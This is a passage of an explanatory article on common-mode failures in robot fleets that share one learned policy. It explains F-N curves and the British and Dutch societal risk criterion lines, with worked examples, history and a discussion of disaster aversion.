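# Fleet-wide correlated failures and societal risk criteria

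## Common-mode failure and the F-N curve

Many robots act on a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings into actions, and a maker can install the same policy in every machine it sells. A fleet is all the machines in service that run one policy or depend on the same servers. The machines share the policy's flaws, so a single event or software update can make many of them fail at once. Regulators of chemical plants, dams and aircraft have long dealt with rare accidents that kill many people, and they often limit such accidents separately from the danger to any one person. They commonly use the F-N curve, a graph of how often accidents of each size happen.

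This example compares 10,000 human workers with 10,000 robots that all run the same policy, and assumes that both groups have the same average injury rate. Private employers in the United States recorded 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses (Annual) News Release*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). At that rate, 10,000 workers would have about 230 cases a year, or 0.63 a day. If the cases are independent, five or more fall on the same day about once every five or six years, and ten or more about once every 1.8 million years.

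In this invented example, the robots also injure an average of 230 people a year. Half of those injuries, 115 a year, are scattered like the ones human workers cause. The other half come from bad software updates, which occur once every ten years on average and injure 1,150 people in one morning. In most years, the robots injure half as many people as the human workforce does. A safety officer who compares five years of records has about a 60% chance of seeing no such update, and will then conclude that the robots are twice as safe.

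Human workers are not perfectly independent either. Gelman (2026) reports in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* that recorded workplace illnesses fell from 544,600 in 2020, when COVID-19 entered the records as a respiratory illness, to 109,400 in 2025. But workforces rarely share a cause of failure like a virus, and two workers in different cities seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

Even a weak correlation between robots can make daily injury totals vary much more in a large fleet. Suppose each of n robots injures one person on a given day with probability p, and the correlation between any two robots is ρ. The variance of the day's total is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For the 10,000 robots above, the standard deviation is about 0.8 injuries a day if they are independent. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 8, while the average stays at 0.63. Among ten robots, the same correlation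 would increase the variance by only 9%.

### What a fleet has in common

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. In a common-mode failure, several units fail in the same way because of one shared cause. American nuclear regulators asked reactor makers to look for such failures as early as 1969, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now calls them common-cause failures. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff who review digital control systems, describes how they arise in software. A design defect survives verification and testing and remains undetected in every redundant copy. An event or unexpected plant condition, called the trigger, then activates the defect in all the copies. As a result, a safety function may fail to act, or it may act when it isn't needed. The rough equivalents for a robot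 are freezing and making an unwanted movement.

There are some data on how often this happens in nuclear plants. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) recounts a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of reports that US plants filed between January 2005 and May 2016. Brookhaven found 97 events that involved digital systems, and classed 18 of them as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. "Potential" carries some weight there, and a few of the 18 had hardware causes, such as a wrongly tightened valve. Still, a share near one in five is far from what independence would predict. (Reliability engineers have a related number, the beta factor, for the share of a unit's failure rate that comes from causes which fail all similar units together.)

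For robots, it helps to sort the shared causes into four kinds.

Robots that share a flaw can all fail at once when they meet the same trigger. If their policy mistakes the glare of low sun on a wet floor for open space, every robot near an east-facing loading door will make that mistake within the same hour on the first bright morning after rain. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single odd input can make all the software agents built on one large language model fail, and how their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. Robots that check each other's perception would have this problem too if they all used the same perception model.

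A faulty update can make a whole fleet fail on an ordinary day. Suppose the maker changes how hard the grippers close and sends the new version to every robot overnight. At the start of the shift, every robot drops what it lifts. One precaution is a staged release, in which the maker sends the new version to a small part of the fleet first and to the rest only after a check.

Robots can also lose a shared server or network. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run with 96 robots in which a host computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped within two minutes of each other. The fleet as a whole kept working, but it would have stopped entirely if every robot had depended on that host.

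The last kind is an attack, in which someone searches for the flaw and chooses when to exploit it. For example, a thief might find a printed pattern that makes a security robot ignore him, and sell the pattern. The shared weakness may extend beyond one maker's machines. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that smaller models trained to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, can inherit its exploitable defects. Two fleets with different policies could then be open to the same attack.

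People often compare this to farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk that the whole harvest fails. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the analogy is too hasty to settle anything. The paper does find that several algorithms have an informational advantage over one when the single algorithm is only about as good as each of them. This condition matters for robots because, if one policy is much safer than its rivals, a fleet that runs only that policy may well have fewer expected deaths than a mixed fleet but more deaths on its worst day.

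### Failures in one morning and failures over months

One flaw can also kill people one at a time. Suppose a fleet's control policy fails to recognise a person lying on the ground, which any given robot very rarely encounters, and twelve people die in twelve towns over a year. The deaths share a cause, but they are twelve accidents with one death each, and the operator can take the fleet out of service after the second or third. If a faulty update kills twelve people on the same morning, the operator has no time to learn from the early deaths.

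The NRC draws a similar boundary in its database of common-cause failures. An event qualifies only if two or more components fail or are defective, the failures or defects occur close enough together to put the system's task in doubt, they share a single cause, and the failures lie within the component's defined boundary. Twelve deaths spread over a year would probably not meet the timing condition. NRC staff also distinguish cascades from common-cause failures. If a robot's battery dies in an aisle and forty other robots pile up behind it, the event is a cascade, because it began with one random fault and the other forty robots have no defect.

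If an update to a fleet causes twelve deaths in twelve towns on one morning, a regulator has to decide whether to count one accident or twelve. Flood engineers have faced the same question. In the Netherlands, a dike ring is an area that dikes and high ground protect from flooding, and in the 1953 flood the sea broke through at about 140 places in roughly ten of today's dike rings. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant, in *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, treat simultaneous floods like these as a single event and add up the deaths. It seems right to treat a fleet the same way, since the deaths have a single cause, as the floods did, and a regulator who counted town by town would record only small accidents.

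### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person. Multiplying it by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of deaths per year, listed as "potential loss of life" in *risk metrics*, a set of definitions from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). If a million people live and work among robots and each has a risk of one in a million per year, the expected number is one death per year.

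Individual risk does not depend on the total number of machines. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a car with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per year of causing a death through technical failure. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year with 1,000 such cars on the road and 100 a year with ten million. The public may well object to 100 deaths a year, although no single driver is in more danger.

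Individual risk also doesn't show how deaths cluster. One expected death a year among a million people could mean about one fatal accident each year, or one accident in a thousand years that kills a thousand. Each person's annual risk is one in a million either way. Societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill several people, distinguishes the two cases because it is described by how often accidents of each size occur. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that some safety engineers use the term only when the victims are members of the public, and say "group risk" when they are workers. A warehouse fleet would then fall under group risk and a fleet of delivery robots mostly under societal risk. The arithmetic is the same, and "societal risk" here covers both.

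### Building an F-N curve

An F-N curve starts from a list of accident types, each with a yearly frequency f and a number of deaths. The list below uses invented numbers for an imaginary robot fleet.

| Accident type | Deaths, N | Frequency per year, f | Frequency of N or more deaths, F(N) | Expected deaths per year, f × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot strikes one person | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1240 | 0.100 |
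| A robot drops a heavy load on a group | 3 | 0.02 | 0.0240 | 0.060 |
| A battery fire spreads through a building | 10 | 0.003 | 0.0040 | 0.030 |
| Many robots meet one trigger | 30 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.024 |
| A faulty update reaches the whole fleet | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |

The fourth column is a running total of the third, starting from the bottom row. Accidents with 100 or more deaths happen 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. Accidents with 30 or more deaths include these and the 30-death accidents, so F(30) = 0.0002 + 0.0008 = 0.0010. Adding 0.003 gives F(10) = 0.0040, and so on up to F(1) = 0.1240, the frequency of all fatal accidents, or about one every eight years.

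The curve plots F(N) on the vertical axis against N on the horizontal axis. F(N) never rises as N increases. It steps down from 0.1240 at one death to 0.0240 at two and three deaths, 0.0040 from four to ten, and so on. Both axes are logarithmic, so each factor of ten takes up the same length. On ordinary axes, the frequency of the largest accident would sit at 1/620 of the graph's height, and readers could not tell it from zero.

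The expected deaths in the last column sum to 0.234 a year. The same number comes out of the curve, by adding F(N) over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

0.1240 × 1 + 0.0240 × 2 + 0.0040 × 7 + 0.0010 × 20 + 0.0002 × 70 = 0.234

For any list of accidents, the sum of F(N) over all N equals the expected number of deaths. An accident that kills 30 people adds its frequency to each value from F(1) to F(30), so the sum counts it 30 times, once per death. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* expresses this geometrically, with expected deaths equal to the area under the curve. That holds only on linear axes. On the logarithmic graph, the range from 30 to 100 deaths takes up about a quarter of the width but contributes only 6% of the sum.

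Two activities can have the same expected number of deaths a year but very different F-N curves. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, compare a system that kills 10 people once in ten years with one that kills 100 people once in a hundred years. Both have one expected death a year. The first system's curve is flat at 0.1 a year and ends at 10 deaths, while the second's is flat at 0.01 a year and ends at 100.

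Correlation alone can change the shape of an F-N curve, as Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant show with two dike rings. Each ring floods with yearly probability P, and each flood kills N people. If the two never flood together, the yearly probability of a flood is 2P and it kills N people. If they always flood together, the probability is P and the flood kills 2N. Expected deaths are 2PN per year in both cases, but the curve for the second is lower and extends to 2N deaths.

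The frequencies can come from accident records or from a model of the risks, according to *Accident Risk Assessment* from the Swiss Paul Scherrer Institute. N can also count injuries or other harm. A new kind of fleet has few records, and its worst accidents are the least likely to appear in them. Models may not fill this gap. In its guidance on digital control systems, the NRC takes the view that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a common-cause failure is, although engineers can still study the consequences. So it may be fairly easy to establish how many robots a bad update could reach, but for a real fleet, the 0.0002 in the bottom row of the table would be mostly judgement.

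### Criterion lines

To limit societal risk, a regulator can draw a criterion line on the graph and require the curve to stay on or below it. The general form is

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

where C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths, and a sets how fast the allowed frequency falls as deaths rise. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − a log N, which is a straight line with slope −a on the F-N graph. A regulator may add cut-offs, for instance a number of deaths that no accident may exceed at any frequency.

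With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 it must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the gentler line risk neutral and the steeper one risk averse. The steeper line reflects disaster aversion, the view that one accident with many deaths is worse than the same deaths spread over many accidents. The comparison below shows the imaginary fleet against both lines, with C set at 0.2 for illustration.

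| Deaths, N | F(N) of the fleet | Allowed at slope −1 | Allowed at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1240 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0240 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 0.0010 | 0.0067 | 0.00022 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The fleet's curve stays within the −1 line at every number of deaths and comes closest to it at one death. It exceeds the −2 line from three deaths upward, by a factor of ten at 100 deaths. The choice of slope therefore determines whether the operator has to work on accidents in which a robot strikes one person or on those caused by updates that reach every robot.

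A line with slope −1 is "neutral" in the sense that, if a curve lay on it, accidents with 100 to 999 deaths would add about as much to expected deaths as accidents with 10 to 99. On a line with slope −2, they would add about a tenth as much.

C must be chosen separately, and the limits that regulators have adopted differ by a factor of more than 100, according to TÜV Rheinland's comparison. One way to choose it is to look at the risks society already accepts. TU Delft describes how engineers who designed a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay persuaded the regulator by plotting the site's calculated risk beside that of existing engineering works around the world. There are few existing robot fleets to use in such a comparison.

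The formula can also set a stricter limit on correlated failures than on separate ones. Suppose each of k robots has a fault that kills one person, with yearly frequency f. If the robots fail separately, single deaths occur kf times a year, and the criterion requires kf ≤ C. If one shared cause makes them all fail together, k deaths occur at once with frequency f, and the criterion requires f ≤ C/k^a, or k^a × f ≤ C. At a slope of −1 (a = 1), the two conditions are identical. At a slope of −2 (a = 2), the shared fault must be k times rarer than each separate fault would have to be. For 100 robots, it must be 100 times rarer.

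## The British and Dutch limits on accidents with many deaths

British regulators use a criterion line with a slope of −1 and Dutch regulators use one with a slope of −2, so only the Dutch line is stricter on correlated failures than on separate ones. Both countries took the idea of a criterion line from nuclear engineering, where it was first used to limit radioactive releases.

### Farmer's line for reactor accidents

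Nuclear regulators in the 1960s picked a few severe accidents and required every reactor to withstand them. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer found this arbitrary. At a conference in Vienna in 1967, he proposed that engineers consider a whole range of accidents and estimate the probability and consequences of each.

Farmer drew a graph with the size of a release on one axis and its frequency on the other, and a line that no accident should cross. He measured releases in curies of iodine-131, a volatile fission product important in reactor accidents. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), give the line's slope as −1.5. An accident with ten times the release must therefore be about 32 times rarer, so it adds only about a third as much to the expected release.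 Farmer also wanted each reactor to cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year.

Farmer first drew the line with a slope of −1 and later made it steeper. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) reproduces both diagrams. Wellock explains that Farmer made the change because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. British papers from 1969 onward used a slope of −1 again.

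Farmer's line differs from an F-N criterion line in two ways. First, it limits releases rather than deaths. A release that kills nobody on a remote coast might kill many people near a city, so engineers had to work out the deaths separately for each site. Second, Farmer compared accidents with the line one at a time. Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, pointed out that many accidents just under the line could add up to more risk than the line seemed to allow. Suppose the line permits a certain release once in 100,000 years, and a reactor has 30 different faults that could each cause it slightly less often than that. All 30 pass, but the release happens about once in 3,300 years. Farmer had assumed that only a few accidents would lie near the line. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) describe the difference statistically, with Farmer's line as a probability density and an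 F-N line as a limit on cumulative frequency.

Dutch analysts had the same trouble with chemical plants, as Ben Ale, who has worked on risk since the 1970s, recalls in *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014). A tank or pipe can leak in endless ways, so the analysts calculated a limited number of scenarios and let each one represent a class of leaks. When they plotted frequency against deaths, the shape of the resulting cloud of points depended heavily on how they had divided the classes. The F-N curve was much more stable. If an analyst splits one scenario into ten similar ones, each new point has a tenth of the original frequency, but F(N) doesn't change.

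By the end of the 1970s, British nuclear engineers were also writing limits in deaths. G. H. Kinchin, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate, suggested that all the country's reactors together should be about as dangerous as meteorites. He assumed 100 reactors and gave each a hundredth of the total risk. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a Canadian proposal from the same period that limited radiation doses. It did not specify how to treat human errors, or other conditions that could make a reactor's normal equipment and its safety systems fail at the same time.

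### Canvey Island

Canvey Island lies in the Thames estuary, east of London, and in the 1970s its residents lived close to large industrial installations. According to the handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the dispute that led to the British criterion began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for an additional refinery. After a public inquiry, two ministers asked the Health and Safety Commission in 1976 to investigate the risks from all existing and proposed installations. The Secretary of State for Employment announced the report in Parliament on 20 June 1978 (Hansard, 1978). Kinchin's directorate had done the analysis, so the same office brought nuclear risk methods to the chemical industry.

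*Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie*, an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin, gives some of the results. The existing installations gave a person on Canvey a yearly risk of death of 530 in a million, which improvements would reduce to 130. With the proposed installations included, the risk was 920 in a million before improvements and 140 after them. On these figures, the improvements affected the risk more than the new installations did.

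*Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that the consultants Cremer and Warner reviewed the Canvey report in 1980 and found several large uncertainties in its estimates of both probabilities and consequences. Another critic compared this kind of analysis to throwing dice with an unknown number of faces, because nobody can show that the list of failure sequences is complete. A second Canvey report followed in 1981. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

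### The British criterion

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later used that decision as a precedent. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) is a general account of how the regulator decides which risks to allow. It sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For individual risk, the upper boundary is one death in 1,000 per year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. (By that standard, both of the "improved" Canvey figures would be slightly too high.)

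HSE sets a single limit point for accidents with many deaths. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. HSE took the figure from the level of risk that ministers had accepted at Canvey, and its advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed it for the transport of dangerous goods. The figure therefore rests on a political judgement about one place rather than on a national total, which Kinchin had used for reactors.

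The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", which means one that HSE assesses as a whole, such as all the chemical plants and stores that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The definition matters because each activity has its own limit. If one company runs ten plants at one site, their combined frequency of 50-death accidents may not exceed one in 5,000 per year, but if ten companies ran those plants and HSE assessed each company separately, neighbours could face a combined frequency of one in 500. The pipeline and the railway are useful precedents for a robot fleet because they spread one operator's risk over many towns.

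HSE describes the criterion as a guideline that inspectors should read with common sense, and as directly valid only for major industrial installations. It may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also applies more to existing plants than to new development near them. When a developer wants to build houses near a chemical site, HSE starts from individual risk and normally advises against a significant development if that risk is above ten in a million per year.

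One point does not make a line. HSE supplied the rest in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors who assess safety reports under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. The guidance assumes that the point lies on a line with slope −1. In that case C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, and the criterion becomes

F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N

Under this limit, an accident with ten or more deaths is allowed once in 1,000 years, and one with 100 or more once in 10,000 years. HSE set the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower, at 0.0001/N.

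The guidance also converts the two boundaries into potential loss of life, with values of 75,000 and 520. These are 144 times apart instead of 100, probably because the lines have different cut-offs. If the upper line runs from one death to 1,000, the sum of 0.01/N is 0.0749 expected deaths a year, or about 75,000 per million years. If the lower line stops at 100 deaths, its sum is about 519 per million years. Both published values therefore fit a slope of −1.

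HSE preferred expected deaths (potential loss of life) to a measure that gives extra weight to large accidents, because researchers had questioned that weighting. A regulator who uses expected deaths as the measure has no reason to treat correlated failures more strictly than separate ones.

The operator of a site below the upper line must still, by law, reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means adopting every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For a site exactly on the line, with 0.075 expected deaths a year, removing the whole risk would be worth about £124,000 a year at the £1.65 million per death that HSE used in 2008. The guidance mentions a suggestion that operators near the limit should spend up to ten times the benefit, which would be about £1.2 million a year for this site.

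In practice the criterion has been weaker than the word "intolerable" implies. The COMAH guidance labels the region above the line "uncomfortably high", and HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions because of societal risk alone. It asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to leave larger changes until old plants reached the end of their lives. This policy fits poorly with the HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which tells inspectors to consider both individual and societal risk when they judge whether a cost is disproportionate.

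HSE has since withdrawn the COMAH guidance, along with the document that set out the slope, but the 50-death point still stands. HSE still presents *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) as the approach its inspectors use, on a web page updated in July 2024. The consultants Burnup and Smith report that companies also widely use the document to set their own risk boundaries.

### The Dutch line

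The Netherlands has little space between its factories and its homes, and in 1975 a plan to bring tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour started a public argument about how many people an explosion could kill. Explosions had just destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, in 1974, and hit a plant at Beek in the Netherlands, in 1975. The Dutch company DSM owned the Beek plant and part of the Flixborough plant, and the damage at both was far greater than experts had expected.

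After the first Canvey report, Dutch authorities ordered a similar study of six industrial sites near Rotterdam. Industry took part and tried to make the estimates realistic, but according to Ale the estimated potential for disaster was still high, even compared with the country's flood risk. Companies did not want this widely known, and the societal risk results stayed secret for about five years. By then the government had made it compulsory to calculate and publish such risks.

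Another study, of liquefied petroleum gas, reported three numbers for each activity: the expected deaths, the risk to a person at a given place, and the probability that an accident kills a given number of people. The last two became the basis of the Dutch criteria. For new homes and schools near a hazardous site, the limit on individual risk is one in a million per year. For societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, the line is

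F(N) ≤ 10⁻³ / N²

and it applies to each establishment separately. An accident with ten or more deaths may happen once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more once in ten million years. If an accident would certainly kill everyone exposed to it, the individual limit already keeps it below one in a million per year, so the group-risk line demands more only above about 32 deaths.

The Dutch government first treated the line as a limit and later made it a guide value. According to TU Delft, a local authority may approve a plan that exceeds the line, but it has to justify any plan it approves, including one that stays below the line.

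The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, moved further from a numerical test. It uses "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people even inside buildings. Municipalities must consider group risk when they plan for these areas, and can require stronger buildings there.

Dutch policy was never consistent about large accidents. Jongejan (2008) points out in *How safe is safe enough?* that the limit for industrial hazards gives extra weight to accidents with many deaths, while the cost-benefit studies for Dutch flood defences count every death equally. Yet a flood is much more likely than an accident at a chemical plant to kill a thousand people.

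### Deriving the line from a national total

The value 10⁻³ can look arbitrary, but Vrijling and colleagues showed in the 1990s how it can follow from a limit for the whole country. They worked on flood protection, and assumed that accident statistics reveal what society accepts. In the version that TU Delft teaches, the national limit is

E + kσ ≤ 100b

Here E and σ are the expected value and standard deviation of the number of deaths a year from an activity in the whole country. The factor k, set at 3, represents aversion to large accidents. The policy factor b is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory.

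Suppose the country has A installations. Each has an accident with yearly probability p, and every accident kills N people. For one installation, the expected number of deaths is pN and the variance is p(1 − p)N², or almost exactly pN² when p is small. If the installations are independent, their variances add up. The national standard deviation is then

σ = N√(Ap)

The expected deaths, ApN, are small in comparison when accidents are rare and large, so Vrijling and colleagues can leave them out. The limit becomes kN√(Ap) ≤ 100b, and solving it for p gives

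p ≤ C / N², with C = (100b / (k√A))²

With b = 0.03, k = 3 and A = 1,000, C = (3 / 94.9)² = 10⁻³, which gives the Dutch line. The slope is −2 because the standard deviation, σ, is proportional to N but only to the square root of p.

The approximation is close for large accidents. Including the expected deaths lowers the allowed probability by less than 1% for an accident with 100 deaths, 6% for one with ten deaths, and 37% for one with a single death.

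TU Delft's example contains an error. It compares a system that kills one person with probability 0.01 a year and a system that kills 100 people with probability 0.0001, and finds standard deviations of 0.0995 and 0.1000. The published formula for the variance has N where it should have N². The correct standard deviation for the second system is 1.0, ten times that of the first. With the published numbers, the national limit would hardly distinguish the two systems. The correction makes the limit stricter for the larger accident, as the example should illustrate. The error does not affect the formula for C.

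The choice of b is more doubtful. The Dutch limit on individual risk corresponds to b = 0.01, the value for a factory, but the derivation needs b = 0.03 to arrive at C = 10⁻³. With b = 0.01, C would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is nine times stricter. Vrijling and colleagues probably chose 0.03 to match an existing line. The derivation is still useful because it shows which assumptions the line depends on.

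### Installations that fail together

One of those assumptions is that installations fail independently. This is reasonable for a thousand chemical sites with different owners and equipment, but much less so for a thousand robots with the same learned policy. The published derivation covers only independent installations. The extension below applies the same steps to installations that always fail together.

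If all A installations fail at once, one event kills AN people with probability p. The expected number of deaths is still ApN. The standard deviation is now

σ = AN√p

instead of N√(Ap). The √A in the formula for C becomes A, so that

C = (100b / (kA))² = (3 / 3,000)² = 10⁻⁶

Each installation must therefore be a thousand times safer than before, although the expected deaths at a given p have not changed. If a regulator overlooked the shared cause and allowed each installation the usual 10⁻³/N², kσ would be about 95, whereas the national limit is 3.

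Installations may also fail in independent groups of m, which makes the national variance m times larger than for single failures and reduces C by the same factor. The table shows this for 1,000 installations and ten deaths at each.

| How the installations fail | C | Allowed probability per installation | Deaths in one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10⁻³ | 1 in 100,000 per year | 10 |
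| In groups of 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1 million per year | 100 |
| In groups of 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 million per year | 1,000 |
| All together | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 million per year | 10,000 |

With these values of b and k, all four rows satisfy the same rule, that an event that kills M people may happen at most 1/M² times a year in the whole country. In the first row, each of 1,000 installations may have one ten-death accident every 100,000 years, which makes one every 100 years nationally. In the last row, an accident with 10,000 deaths may happen once every 100 million years.

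Even a weak correlation between installations can lower C substantially. If any two of the A installations have correlation ρ, C is divided by 1 + (A − 1)ρ, the same factor that increased the variance of daily injuries in a robot fleet. With 1,000 installations and a correlation of 0.01, C is about eleven times lower. When a shared cause makes every installation fail at once, ρ is close to the beta factor, so a cause of only 1% of each installation's failures would have this effect.

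Floods are a real example of grouped failures. TU Delft applies the formula to 100 Dutch dike rings with b = 0.1 and gets a limit of 0.11/N² for each ring. The printed calculation has 1,000 where the formula has 100, but the result is right. The formula treats the rings as independent, although about ten of today's rings flooded together in 1953. If rings always flooded in groups of ten, the limit for each would fall to 0.011/N².

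A regulator also has to decide how much of the national total one group of machines may use. The limit of 10⁻⁶/N² lets the 1,000 installations use all of it, as they did when they were independent. If the regulator instead counted them as one establishment and applied the Dutch line to their combined deaths, the limit would be 10⁻³/(1,000N)², or 10⁻⁹/N², which is another thousand times stricter.

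### How far national lines differ

The gap between the British and Dutch lines widens with the number of deaths. The British line allows 10N times the Dutch frequency, which is 100 times at ten deaths and 10,000 times at 1,000. Hong Kong's line for hazardous installations falls between them over most of this range. Its slope is −1, like the British line's, but its C is 0.001, and it rules out accidents with more than 1,000 deaths at any frequency.

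| Deaths, N | Britain, 0.01/N | Hong Kong, 0.001/N | Netherlands, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 50,000 years | once in 2.5 million years |
| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years | once in 1 billion years |

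These frequencies are for one site. If 1,000 independent sites all lay exactly on the British line, an accident with 100 or more deaths would happen somewhere in the country about every ten years, compared with about every 10,000 years on the Dutch line. Neither country expects most of its sites to be that close to the line, and HSE's rule is an upper limit for the worst sites.

The two lines are also applied differently, so the real difference in safety is probably much smaller than it looks in the table. A British operator below the line still has to keep spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A Dutch authority could approve a site above the line if it gave its reasons. With these rules, the stricter Dutch line can easily permit more risk than the British one.

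Jongejan argues that regulators shouldn't try to make such lines uniform. He treats individual limits as a matter of fairness, since everyone deserves some minimum protection, and societal limits as a matter of efficiency, so a different line makes sense where extra safety costs much more or much less than usual. This justifies different limits for chemical plants and dams. It explains less well why two neighbouring countries' limits differ by a factor of 1,000 for a chemical accident with 100 deaths, when their plants use much the same technology.

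Other regulators have also adopted F-N methods. TU Delft lists dams in the United States and Canada as examples, and Ireland's energy regulator, CER, uses the F-N measure of societal risk in its *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* for petroleum operators. As of 2026, all that officially remains of the British line is a single point with no slope, and Dutch planners start from the areas an accident could reach.

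## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

Suppose a regulator can prevent either one accident with 100 deaths or 100 accidents with one death each. A criterion line with a slope of −1 treats the two as equally bad. A line with a slope of −2 treats the large accident as 100 times as bad as the 100 small ones combined. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj converts this into money. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, preventing the 100 small accidents is worth 700 million francs and preventing the large one is worth 70 billion. Preventing an accident with 1,000 deaths would be worth 7 trillion francs, while the world's annual economic output is less than 100 trillion.

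Regulators choose between risks more often than between certain deaths. One activity might kill one person every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of killing 100. Both have one expected death a year, but the number of deaths varies less with the first. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call a preference for the less variable of two risks with the same average "catastrophe aversion" (another term for disaster aversion), and the opposite preference "catastrophe acceptance".

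### The deaths and their consequences

It is hard to find anyone who thinks that dying with many others makes each death as much worse in itself as a slope of −2 implies. Rheinberger and Treich mention that when Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction in 2004, he valued each life at $28 million to reflect the horror of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million a decade later. By that comparison, extinction makes each death about 3.5 times worse, while a slope of −2 implies that each death in an accident that kills 100 people is 100 times worse than a death in an accident that kills one.

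Most other arguments for disaster aversion concern what happens to the survivors. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two thirds of the US population. The expected deaths are equal, but he thinks the second deserves priority. A country that lost two thirds of its people would also lose most of the institutions the survivors depend on. The same reasoning applies on a small scale to the American president and vice president, who don't fly together.

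Large accidents can also overload rescue services. A hospital that can treat ten burn patients at a time may save most of 100 patients who arrive over a year, but lose many of them if they all arrive in one evening. The extra deaths expected from this overload should be counted in N. An analyst who has already counted them there shouldn't also give the accident extra weight because of the overload.

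Loss of trust is harder to count. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue that people read accidents as signals of future trouble, and that the number of deaths is a poor measure of that signal. The public may learn nothing new about buses from a crash on an icy road that kills thirty people, but if a robot kills one person for reasons its maker can't explain, people may doubt every robot of that type. Slovic and his colleagues therefore reject calculating social harm from N alone, whatever the exponent.

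The possible size of an accident can matter a great deal in politics. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, recounts that consultants found a site for a liquefied gas terminal at Oxnard, California, very safe, but also wrote that the worst credible accident could kill up to 70,000 people. The political process then led to a requirement for a remote site, which ruled out Oxnard. Lathrop also notes that deaths can be "bunched" by place, time, cause or an identifiable group of victims. If a faulty update kills twelve people in twelve towns on one morning, the deaths share a time and a cause but not a place. No hospital is overloaded and no town loses many people, so the case for treating this as worse than twelve unrelated deaths depends almost entirely on trust and on the fear that it will happen again.

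One large accident can be better than many small ones in one respect, because it can leave fewer people grieving. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though they don't know which. Each person has a one in four chance of dying however they travel. If they take separate aircraft, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that all of them die, but none will be left to grieve for the others. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together.

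Høj recommends that analysts estimate the indirect consequences of a large accident and add them to the deaths, instead of representing them with a steeper criterion line. In his example, a slope of −2 implies about 69 billion francs of indirect harm from an accident with 100 deaths. An analyst can at least check whether lost trade, closed plants and public fear could plausibly cost that much.

### A conflict with fairness

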